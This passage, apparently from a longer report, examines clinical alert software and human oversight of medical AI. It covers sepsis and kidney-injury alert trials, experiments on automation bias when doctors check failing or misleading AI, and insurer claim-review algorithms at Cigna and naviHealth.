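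- Of the 30,902 without sepsis, 12.4% (100% minus 87.6%) had one anyway, which makes about 3,832 false alerts.
- PPV = 650 / (650 + 3,832) = 14.5%.

(Rounding the prevalence to 3.3% before applying the formula gives 14.6%.) An alert is informative because it multiplies the odds of sepsis by 0.62 / 0.124, or 5. But the odds start at about 1 to 29, so even after an alert they are only about 1 to 6.

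Showing alerts only for groups in which sepsis is more common does not always improve the PPV, and at Tufts it would have failed for age. Sepsis was ten times as common in patients over 69 as in those under 34 (7.0% against 0.7%), yet the PPV was lower in the older group (13.7% against 22.9%). This was because specificity was only 67.8% in the older group, against 99.2% in the younger one, presumably because older patients in hospital often have abnormal readings for other reasons.

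### The same scores, hour by hour

A nurse has to judge each alert as it comes, without knowing whether or when the patient will develop sepsis. To get closer to that situation, Tuttle and colleagues ran a second analysis on the same patients. Every hour, starting two hours after admission, they took each patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began within the next eight. The average AUC fell to 0.62 and the PPV to 4%, which means 24 false positives for every true one.

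If a patient has a high score on Monday and develops sepsis on Wednesday, the hourly analysis counts Monday's score as a false alarm. The per-patient analysis excludes that score because it uses only scores from the last eight hours before onset, and it counts the case as a success if the score is high on Wednesday. Half of the patients without sepsis also left within five hours, so the model had little time to raise a false alarm about them. For these reasons, the researchers regard the per-patient AUC as biased upwards.

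The hourly ratio of 24 to 1 counts positive checks, not on-screen pop-ups, because one high score counts in at least two successive hourly checks. The AUC of 0.62 is an average of separate AUCs for each hour of the stay, so it compares patients only with others who arrived equally long ago. It doesn't measure any ability of the model to rank new arrivals above patients on their third day, which matters because 72% of the sepsis cases began within 12 hours.

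A hospital can reasonably use the per-patient figures if it wants a daily list of patients for a doctor to review, but the hourly figures are more accurate for alerts that interrupt people.

### What muting can silence

Hospitals often reduce interruptions by muting an alert for some hours after it fires. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the hourly AUC dropped to 0.53, barely better than chance.

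Suppose a patient's score reaches 30 at 2 a.m. A nurse examines him, finds only a fast pulse after surgery and dismisses the alert, and the software mutes further alerts until 10 a.m. He develops sepsis at 11. Under the study's eight-hour rule, the first alert was false because it came nine hours before the sepsis. A new alert from 3 a.m. onward would have been correct, but nobody sees one until 10, an hour before onset. His score may have climbed to 80 by then. The researchers suspect that this pattern is common, because patients who later develop sepsis often trigger early false alerts, and if so, muting would most affect the patients who most need an alert.

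But the 0.53 figure probably overstates the danger. If the same patient had developed sepsis at 8 a.m., the 2 a.m. alert would have been correct and given the nurse six hours' warning. An analysis that treats the muted hours as negative predictions would still count several misses, although the hospital would have lost only reminders. The simulation also muted every alert, regardless of what a nurse might have thought of it. And because no nurse saw any alerts, the simulation could not measure whether muting makes people pay more attention to the alerts that remain.

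Wong, Currey and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute at four other health systems and recommend muting. The simulated mute left far fewer alerts, but most of those were false. Neither group measured how muting affects patients, so the disagreement is unresolved. A cautious hospital could allow a steep rise in the score to trigger an alert during the mute.

Clinicians may mute an alert without knowing it. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (Hijjawi and Ssentongo, 2026) reports a 2022 survey of trainee doctors at a Pennsylvania hospital with a simpler, rule-based sepsis alert. The alert appeared whenever a doctor opened the chart of a patient who met the criteria. Recording a reason for not treating the patient suppressed it for a time, but the screen did not show this, and 36 of the 80 trainees who knew the alert were unaware of the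 options for suppressing it. The menu also had no option for patients already on treatment, a frequent complaint. Only 13.7% of the trainees answered the survey, and those annoyed by the alert may have been more likely to respond.

### Better results elsewhere

Version 2 has done better at other hospitals. Wong, Currey and colleagues studied 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had retrained it on their own patients. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) silently ran a retrained version on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, another Boston-area system.

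| Health system | AUC per patient | AUC per prediction | PPV per patient | PPV per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tufts (not retrained) | 0.86 | 0.62 | 14.5% | 4% |
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.75 | 13% | 3% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.81 | 26% | 4% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.84 | 25% | 5% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 0.85 | 20% | 5% |
| Mass General Brigham | 0.89 | 0.84 | 11% | not given |

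The per-prediction figures cover the next 8 hours at Tufts and Mass General Brigham and the next 12 hours at the other four. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 and Emory needed 37, so a score that would trigger an alert at one hospital might not trigger one at another.

Tufts appears to be an outlier in the third column. It was a single regional system using the general version, and its researchers expect that retraining would help. Their method of averaging the AUC hour by hour may also explain some of the gap. But the last column hardly varies, because few patients develop sepsis in any 12-hour period. Even where the model ranks patients well, about 95 of every 100 positive predictions are not followed by sepsis within 12 hours.

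The better results may be slightly inflated. Staff at the four health systems saw live alerts, and a case counted as sepsis only if a doctor had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert could therefore be counted as correct partly because it had prompted those orders. Sepsis rates did not rise when version 2 arrived, which is somewhat reassuring, but the same hospitals had already been showing alerts from version 1.

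Dutta's hospitals avoided this problem by keeping the model silent, but the AUC depended heavily on who was in the sample. Two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75 instead of 0.89. It was also 0.75 when the researchers counted only scores from before a doctor ordered a lactate test, a common early step when sepsis is suspected. The overall AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition of sepsis.

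Version 2 seems able to alert clinicians to some cases before they act. In the cases it caught at the four health systems, its score crossed the threshold a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first order suggesting that a clinician suspected sepsis. The study was not designed to determine whether this lead time saved lives.

The number of false alerts depends on the model as well as on how rare sepsis is. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores that predict death or a move to intensive care within 24 hours. With thresholds set to catch about half of these events, 17.3% of the positive readings from eCART, a machine-learning model, were correct, compared with 9.5% for the National Early Warning Score, which a nurse can work out by hand, and 6.3% for Epic's Deterioration Index. Edelson is affiliated with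 the company that makes eCART, but that company does not make the National Early Warning Score, which also outperformed Epic's index.

### TREWS at Johns Hopkins

Clinicians at five Johns Hopkins hospitals responded to most of the alerts from another model, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). Between April 2018 and March 2020, it screened 469,419 encounters and flagged 31,591. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, 73% of them within three hours. A design choice described in the paper may have helped. After feedback from clinicians, the developers delayed the alert until there was a sign of organ dysfunction, which gives doctors less warning but something they can see.

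A doctor who opens a TREWS alert can review the data behind it and record whether the patient has sepsis. This gives the hospitals the kind of override record that ordinary drug alerts lack, and researchers can link it to what happened next. Clinicians confirmed 38% of the alerts they evaluated. Only about half of the patients whose alerts they confirmed met the researchers' own later definition of sepsis, and clinicians did not confirm 29% of the evaluated alerts for patients who did meet it.

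Clinicians were more likely to dismiss a correct alert in the evening or at night, or when the patient was severely ill in other ways or lacked the typical symptoms of sepsis. But a model is most useful when a case doesn't look like sepsis. Clinicians were also slower to evaluate alerts after a day with many of them, which is consistent with alert fatigue.

A further analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. Patients whose alerts were confirmed by a clinician within three hours had an in-hospital death rate 3.3 percentage points lower, or about 19% lower in relative terms, after adjustment for their presentation and severity of illness. They also received antibiotics nearly two hours earlier.

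Patients were not randomly assigned to prompt or late confirmation. Doctors confirm alerts quickly when the case is clear or they already suspect sepsis, and these patients may do better with or without the software. Doctors more often dismissed alerts for patients with complicated illnesses, who are more likely to die anyway. Statistical adjustment can account for these differences only as far as the medical record captures them. Every patient in the comparison also had an alert, so it could show at most that responding promptly helps, not whether the hospitals would have had more deaths without TREWS.

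### Randomized trials of sepsis alerts

Trials comparing care with and without an alert have had mixed results. At Stanford, Downing and colleagues randomized about 1,100 patients and reported in 2019 that an alert made no difference to how many received new antibiotics within three hours. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a single-centre trial in Thailand in which 68% of sepsis patients in the group with a machine-learning alert received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, against about 60% under standard care.

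Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) tested the first Epic model, the one with the poor AUC, in MetroHealth's emergency department. The alert went to the department's pharmacist as well as the doctors. Among 598 patients, the median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3, and patients in the alert group spent more days alive and out of hospital over the following four weeks. The trial was small and limited to one department, but it suggests that a weak model can be useful if its alert reaches someone who can do the next task, in this case getting the antibiotic to the patient.

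The largest trial, which Arabi and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2025, involved 60,055 patients on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals. The wards introduced alerts in a random order. After adjustment, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alerts (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%). The software used a short rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness, with no machine learning. Because every ward had the alerts in the later part of the trial, and the trial overlapped with the COVID-19 pandemic, the result depends on how well the analysis separated the effect of the alerts from other changes over time. The trial is still the best evidence that a sepsis alert can save lives, but it provides little evidence on whether a more sophisticated model would save more.

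### Kidney-injury alerts

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function. Software can detect it from routine blood tests by checking whether the level of creatinine, a waste product, has risen by a set amount. The alert identifies patients whose results already meet the standard definition rather than predicting whose will, so it is nearly always correct in that narrow sense. A trial of the alert shows what can go wrong when false alerts are not the main problem.

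Wilson and colleagues ran such a trial at six hospitals in the Yale New Haven system and published it in the *BMJ* in 2021. They randomized 6,030 patients with acute kidney injury. For about half of them, a doctor who opened the record saw a pop-up with a set of suggested orders. The rest received usual care, without the pop-up. Within 14 days, 21.3% of the alert group and 20.9% of the usual-care group had died, needed dialysis or developed worse kidney injury. The relative risk was 1.02, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.13, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a small one.

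At the two non-teaching hospitals, which had 765 of the patients, 15.6% of the alert group died, compared with 8.6% of the usual-care group. If the groups were about equal in size, that is roughly 60 deaths in the alert group and 33 in the usual-care group.

The cause of the worse outcomes is unknown. The alerts may have reached different people, since trainees place many of the orders at a teaching hospital and can discuss a warning with a senior doctor, while a doctor at a smaller hospital may have to act alone. Some doctors may have responded with harmful treatment, such as giving fluids to a patient who already had too much. The alerts increased some kidney-related care, but in the researchers' analysis this did not appear to explain the worse outcomes. The pop-up could also have distracted doctors from a more urgent problem.

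Chance could also explain the finding. Anyone who divides a trial by hospital is likely to find a place where the treatment looks harmful, and these two hospitals supplied only 13% of the patients. The p-value for the deaths was 0.003, low enough to take seriously, but it was not adjusted for the number of comparisons. The finding is a good reason for smaller hospitals to test a kidney alert before switching it on, but it does not prove that such alerts kill people.

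Wilson's group then tried to make the alert more useful by showing it only for patients taking certain drugs that can be risky for injured kidneys, and by naming the drug. In a 5,060-patient trial published in 2023, doctors stopped the drug within a day slightly more often with the alert (61.1% of patients) than without it (55.9%). Fewer patients with the alert died, received dialysis or had worsening injury (23.1% versus 25.3%), but this difference could be due to chance.

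In 2024 the group reported a trial of 4,003 patients in which a kidney doctor and a pharmacist reviewed each patient and wrote individual recommendations. The treating doctors carried out 33.8% of the recommended actions within a day when they received the advice, and 24.3% when it was hidden from them. Outcomes were no better. Of the patients whose doctors received the advice, 19.8% died, needed dialysis or got worse, compared with 18.4% under usual care. Doctors ignored most of the advice, so better uptake might have changed the result. But there are also few treatments for a kidney injury that has already happened, and if that is the main obstacle, neither a more accurate alert nor a better workflow will help these patients much.

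## Experiments with doctors who supervise a failing AI

A hospital that asks doctors to check an AI's answers also depends on them to notice if the AI stops working properly. A model's performance can deteriorate because of a technical fault, bad input data, a cyberattack or a change in the patients it sees. It would be unethical to break a diagnostic system on a ward to test whether doctors notice, so most of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments in which researchers choose in advance which of the AI's answers will be wrong.

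### Heart sounds and a declining model

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The paper calls them all physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents and 11 were more experienced doctors.

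Participants were told at the start that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, a figure based on a published heart-sound model, but the researchers had edited its recommendations by hand. Participants heard four blocks of ten sounds, half of them normal. The AI classified nine correctly in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the fourth. As a further clue, the picture on the screen in the last block came from a different recording than the sound in the headphones.

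Half of the participants, chosen at random, saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half had to listen and give their own answer before they saw the AI's, and could then change it. Requiring people to answer first is a form of *cognitive forcing*, meant to make them think about the case for themselves. The researchers expected it to help people catch the AI's errors.

Judging first showed no sign of a benefit. Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, when the group that judged first averaged 52% and the other group 65%. The reported standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval of about −2 to 27 percentage points for that gap, so it could be chance and doesn't prove that judging first did harm.

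After the experiment, six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 (37.5%) said so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Most didn't report the decline, even though participants had rejected the AI's answer for 58% of the sounds in the last block. This rate follows from their 58% accuracy in that block, because the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so anyone who was right about a sound had to disagree with the AI.

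Tiredness or harder recordings are unlikely to explain the fall in accuracy, because the answers the judge-first group gave before seeing the AI's were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning.

### Doubting oneself before the machine

Participants became less confident in those unassisted answers, even though the answers stayed about equally accurate. Schlicker and colleagues report that this confidence fell faster than trust in the AI. They suggest that the advertised 96% led people to question their own judgement instead of the system.

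Such self-doubt is reasonable at first. Suppose a doctor is right about 75% of heart sounds alone, believes that the AI is right about 96%, and assumes that the two make their mistakes independently. They can disagree in two ways:

- The AI is right and the doctor is wrong in 0.96 × 0.25 = 24% of cases.
- The doctor is right and the AI is wrong in 0.75 × 0.04 = 3% of cases.

When the doctor and a working AI disagree, the AI is right eight times out of nine, so a doctor who defers to it is making good use of what she was told. But frequent disagreement should make her reconsider. She should expect to disagree with a working AI about 27% of the time, with one that is right half the time in 50% of cases, and with one that is never right in 75%. In a block of ten sounds, that is roughly three, five, and seven or eight disagreements. An increase from three to five is easy to miss if nobody is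 counting, and each disagreement on its own looks like the doctor's mistake.

The evidence that confidence fell faster than trust is limited. On five-point scales, both fell by nearly the same amount, with confidence in the final answers going from 3.39 to 3.04 and trust from 3.40 to 3.03. The difference was in timing, as confidence in the unassisted answers was significantly lower by the third block and trust only by the fourth. But participants rated their confidence after every sound and their trust only after every fifth, and the trust ratings varied more from person to person, so a fall in trust was harder to detect. The researchers call these findings exploratory. The level of trust is more informative. The average rating was still "neutral" in a block where the AI got everything wrong, so that trust was clearly misplaced.

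### Two standards for successful oversight

Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for judging whether oversight has succeeded. The doctor and the AI together should either do better than the AI alone, or do no worse than the doctor alone. No block in their experiment clearly met both standards.

| Block | AI alone | Doctors with AI | Better than the AI alone? | No worse than doctors alone? |
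|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 81% | no | apparently |
| 2 | 60% | above 60% | yes | no |
| 3 | 50% | above 50% | yes | no |
| 4 | 0% | 58% | yes | no |

In the first block, the doctors' involvement lowered accuracy by nine percentage points compared with the AI alone. In the last block, the doctors beat the AI by 58 points, but flipping a coin would have beaten it by almost as much. Beating the AI gets easier as the AI gets worse, so a hospital that used only this standard would record its best results when the AI had failed completely. Comparing doctors with their own unassisted results has the opposite weakness, because poor diagnosticians only have to match their own poor results.

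Which standard a hospital should use depends on whether the AI or a doctor would otherwise decide alone, because the hospital needs to know whether adding the other helps. A hospital that cannot tell whether its AI is currently performing like the AI in the first block or the third needs to check both standards.

### Experience and wrong advice on mammograms

Schlicker's experiment found no effect of experience, but only 11 of its participants were experienced doctors, so it is weak evidence on whether expertise protects against a bad AI. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared experience levels directly. Its 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast-imaging findings. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from an AI. The first ten suggestions were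 all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The group sizes below come from a Radiological Society of North America press release, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

| Readers | Number | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
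| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, the three groups performed almost equally well, so a hospital that tested its readers only while the AI was working would not see how much experience mattered. Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow the AI when it rated an image as more suspicious than it was, which in a screening programme would mean more women called back unnecessarily.

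The experiment had no unassisted baseline, so the whole drop from 80% to 20% cannot be attributed to the AI. Readers might have got some of those 12 mammograms wrong by themselves. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of such studies, adds that 12 errors in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would make, and that the readers' decisions did not affect any patients. Sánchez also describes an experiment in which wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. Some apparent automation bias may just be how people treat advice from any source they consider competent.

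In one small study, an AI's false alarms swayed inexperienced readers but did not change the results of very experienced ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans with and without an AI that raised some false alarms. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the falsely flagged scans as unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

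When the AI misses a cancer, the reader has no alert to inspect and reject, as they would with a false alarm. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues, published in July 2026. Ten readers from British breast screening interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without it and 39% with it. According to *Automation bias in action* (2026), a conference abstract on the same work, readers' eyes also settled less often on those images with AI, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. This drop is small compared with the loss of sensitivity, so looking less is probably not the whole explanation. Readers may also have seen something suspicious and dismissed it.

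### Language models that give wrong diagnoses

A chatbot's diagnosis might be harder to reject than a label on an image because it comes with a fluent argument. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

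The physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. If the errors did not affect scores in the three untouched cases, the loss in the other three was about twice the average gap. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* notes that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some never saw the bad advice. The training did not prevent the harm, but the trial cannot show whether it reduced the harm because every participant had been trained. The trial also had no group without AI, so it is unclear whether the misled physicians did worse than they would have alone.

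Two later experiments reduced the damage by giving doctors more information. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a 2026 trial with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1. Half of the participants saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light rating for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Three other language models produced the ratings, so the doctors didn't have to spot errors unaided. This is sensible as long as the models don't make the same mistakes.

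In a study by breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane and colleagues, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, heatmaps cut automation bias roughly in half. Heatmaps mark the part of an image that influenced the AI, but Pesapane warns in the commentary *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that they don't show why that part mattered and can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

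Doctors can also fail to benefit from a language model that is right. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. By Schlicker's standards, the physicians with GPT-4 did no worse than they would have without it but fell far short of the model alone.

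Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), used the same cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to state where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor. Using it, the 70 clinicians scored 82% or 85%, depending on whether the doctor or the AI went first, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The model alone scored nearly 90%, not significantly more than the clinicians who used it. The trial suggests that much of the problem in Goh's study was how the doctors and the model worked together. However, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases after doctors consulted the AI, and the trial did not test what would happen if the model malfunctioned.

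### Loss of unaided skill

Doctors who rely on an AI for months may become worse at the task they are supposed to check it on. Direct evidence is scarce, and Sánchez's review found one study, by Budzyń and colleagues, of four Polish centres that introduced an AI for spotting polyps during colonoscopy. The study compared only colonoscopies done without the AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 after.

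A fall of six percentage points is large for experienced doctors over so short a time, which is a reason for both concern and caution. The procedures were not randomized, so the patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from the earlier ones. The season or other changes at the centres may also have contributed to the fall. The study also cannot show whether the endoscopists' performance would have recovered after a few weeks without the AI.

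If the effect is real, it also undermines the second oversight standard. A hospital that first measured its doctors' unassisted accuracy after two years of AI use would set the baseline too low. It might wrongly conclude that the AI does no harm, because its doctors would now do just as badly without it. The baseline has to be measured before the AI is introduced, or taken from comparable doctors who don't use it.

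### What the experiments leave out

A doctor on a ward can examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, while Schlicker's participants had only a recording and a line or two about the patient. The extra information should make a failing AI easier to catch. But failures should also be harder to notice in practice, because real doctors are busier and a real malfunction would usually be slower or more intermittent than a drop from 90% to 0% accuracy within 40 cases. The mismatched picture appeared only in the last block, where the AI was also wrong about every sound, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. All the samples are small, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

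A more serious objection is that AI assistance improves results in some of the best studies available. The largest, a Swedish trial called MASAI, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to mammogram reading with or without AI support. Sánchez reports detection rates of 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and a 44% lower reading workload with AI. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 against 1.76), so screening with AI detected more cancers without missing more. RSNA describes a smaller study, by Gommers and colleagues, in which 12 radiologists also detected breast cancer more accurately with AI than without.

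In colonoscopy, the gains from AI look smaller outside trials. In one randomized trial, AI raised the share of procedures in which an adenoma was detected from 40.4% to 54.8%. In the 17,604 procedures analysed in *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection*, the share was 29.5% with AI and 27.3% without.

These results are compatible with the experiments on failure, because a trial of a working system averages over many correct answers and a few wrong ones. Suppose an AI misses one cancer in ten, and readers lose 32 percentage points of sensitivity on those cancers, as in Taib's study. Overall sensitivity would fall by 3.2 points, and a gain of 3.6 points on the other nine-tenths would make up for it. If a malfunction made the AI miss half of all cancers, the loss would be 16 points, and readers would have to gain 32 points on the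 other half, which is impossible if they start from 71%. So MASAI is good evidence for using a working AI in breast screening, but it doesn't show that radiologists would protect patients if the AI broke.

### When judging first has helped

Requiring a judgement before showing the AI's answer has worked better with some tasks than with others. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) randomized 240 trainee teachers, who read descriptions of classroom problems and chose a plan and a reason for it. When the AI's recommendation was misleading, trainees who judged first were right 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the recommendation first. Those who judged first did about as well as trainees who had no AI. When the recommendation was good, the order made no clear difference (65.2% against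 66.2%).

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, got a result closer to Schlicker's. They asked 150 members of the public to judge fictitious criminal cases from witness statements. On the case where the AI was wrong, 66% of those who judged before seeing its assessment gave the right verdict. After they saw it, the share fell to 43%, which was not significantly higher than the 34% among people who had seen the assessment from the start.

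One possible explanation for the difference is that Yan's trainees had chosen a reason as well as an answer, and could check the advice against a written description. Schlicker's participants had to judge the advice from a brief sound and a claim of 96% accuracy. None of the three experiments tested this explanation, and results from trainee teachers may not carry over to doctors.

Having doctors make a diagnosis before they see the AI's answer can also work well when the AI is right and serves as a second reader. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026) showed 231 Turkish emergency physicians chest X-rays, first without and then with an AI's markings. The physicians missed a subtle collapsed lung in 339 readings, and in 211 of these they said they would order a CT scan after seeing the AI's alert. Every alert was correct,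 so the study measured whether physicians would follow the AI, not whether they could tell correct alerts from false ones. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images before seeing an accurate AI's suggestions, then corrected 384 errors and changed 46 correct answers to wrong ones. Neither study had a group that saw the AI's answer first, so the order may not have contributed to the benefit.

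The doctor's first answer can also influence a chatbot. In Everett's trial, one group of doctors gave the model their own diagnoses along with the case. In a sample of these cases, the model's supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model answered first. A second opinion that repeats the first adds little, so the software should produce its answer before it receives the doctor's.

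Pesapane advises radiologists to form their own reading before opening the AI's and to write down each disagreement. Schlicker's experiment gives reason to doubt that forming a reading first is enough to protect the current patient, but the two steps together would produce a useful override record. Across hundreds of cases, a hospital could see whether disagreements had risen from three in ten to five in ten, which no single doctor is in a position to notice. It could also keep measuring how well its doctors do without the AI. Schlicker and colleagues likewise want hospitals and developers to share responsibility for watching for malfunctions. They could compare assisted with unassisted accuracy in their experiment only because half of the participants had to record an answer before seeing the AI's.

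## Insurance reviewers and algorithmic coverage decisions

The doctors in those experiments had little to lose by disagreeing with the AI. Doctors who review claims for American health insurers may have much less freedom to disagree. An insurer can refuse to pay for care that is not *medically necessary*, meaning appropriate or required for the patient's condition, but in many states a company doctor must review the claim first. Two systems, one at Cigna and one at a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, show how much the doctor's role can shrink even though a doctor remains responsible for every denial.

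### Cigna's PxDx

PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, is a list of tests and treatments, each with the diagnoses for which Cigna considers it acceptable. Software compares the codes on a claim with the list and flags any mismatch for denial. Cigna introduced it more than a decade ago for claims of a few hundred dollars, which it had often paid without review because a review could cost as much as the claim.

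In a 2023 investigation, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal records that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, the full-time work of more than 70 doctors for both months. Former employees said the doctors signed denials in batches without seeing any patient records, and one described clicking through 50 in ten seconds. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the two months.

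Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said it created the system to pay for routine screenings faster by automatically approving claims with the right diagnosis codes, and that the reviews don't deny anyone care because they take place after treatment. It has also described PxDx as simple sorting technology that involves no AI. Most of this could be true without contradicting the investigation, since software that quickly approves matching claims can also quickly reject the others. Cigna's account doesn't explain the 1.2 seconds, and the company declined to answer further questions. Nobody outside Cigna knows what share of claims PxDx approves or how many of its denials are wrong.

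In one case, a Cigna doctor denied coverage for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a physician. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he would have needed a test to document one. An outside reviewer reversed the decision seven months after the test. Giving the first doctor more time might not have helped, because the second apparently consulted the records and still gave a bad reason.

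### nH Predict and nursing-home stays

Medicare is the US government's health insurance, mainly for people aged 65 and over. More than half of its beneficiaries are in Medicare Advantage, where the government pays private insurers to cover them. Some of these patients need weeks of nursing or rehabilitation in a skilled nursing facility after leaving hospital. The company naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, manages this care for UnitedHealthcare and other insurers.

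Its software, nH Predict, compares a patient with similar past patients. It estimates how long the patient will stay, how much function they will regain and how much help they will need afterwards. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a court filing supported by sworn statements, describes who decides what:

- Care coordinators, who are mostly nurses and therapists, use nH Predict to plan a patient's discharge and to help set the date of the next coverage review. They can approve more days but cannot deny them.
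- If a coordinator cannot establish that more care is necessary, the case goes to a medical director, a physician who reviews the patient's clinical information. Only medical directors can deny coverage, and they apply Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict.

On this account, the model influences when someone reviews whether a patient still needs care, but not what they decide. Reporting by the health news site STAT suggests that it had more influence. Its reporters, Ross and Herman, obtained records on a patient of another insurer that used naviHealth. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director cited the predicted stay of 16.6 days in arguing that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. This doesn't strictly contradict UnitedHealth's filing, which uses the word "never" only for decisions on admission and describes decisions to end a stay in the present tense. But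 naviHealth's staff ran an nH Predict report whenever they referred a case to a medical director, even for admissions, until the company ended the practice in May 2023.

STAT also reported that naviHealth set targets for how closely stays should match the prediction. Case managers first had to keep stays within 3% of the projected days and later within 1%, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT’s Denied by AI series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024). On a 17-day stay, 1% is about four hours. STAT describes this as an overall target in its summary of the series, in the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, so case managers may have been able to offset a long stay with a short one. STAT also says there that employees who did not comply could lose their jobs.

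The accuracy of nH Predict is unclear, and a target like this would make it hard to measure. If staff end stays near the predicted day, the prediction will look accurate whether or not patients were ready to leave. A fair test would need data on stays that the prediction had not influenced and on what happened to the patients afterwards.

### Why reviewers agree

Agreeing with the software is often the easiest choice for a reviewer. At Cigna, a doctor could accept 50 flags in the time it took to open one file, and a monthly scorecard showed how many PxDx cases each doctor had cleared. A doctor who read every file would have stood out on the scorecard, though ProPublica did not report penalties for slow doctors.

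If STAT's account is right, a naviHealth coordinator who approved another week of care was acting within her formal authority but missing the target. Referring the case to a medical director was safer for her, and it could end the patient's stay. UnitedHealth argued in court that coordinators' performance metrics were irrelevant because coordinators cannot deny care. That argument is weak because targets can affect which cases coordinators refer. The company also offered documents to show that medical directors' pay did not depend on how many requests they approved or denied, but this would not rule out pressure on the coordinators.

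The patient bears most of the cost of a wrong denial. Few patients appeal, so a reviewer who wrongly agrees with the software will rarely hear about the mistake. Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. If it denies 100 claims of $350 each, and five people appeal and win, Cigna pays those five $1,750 in total and keeps $33,250, less the cost of handling the appeals.

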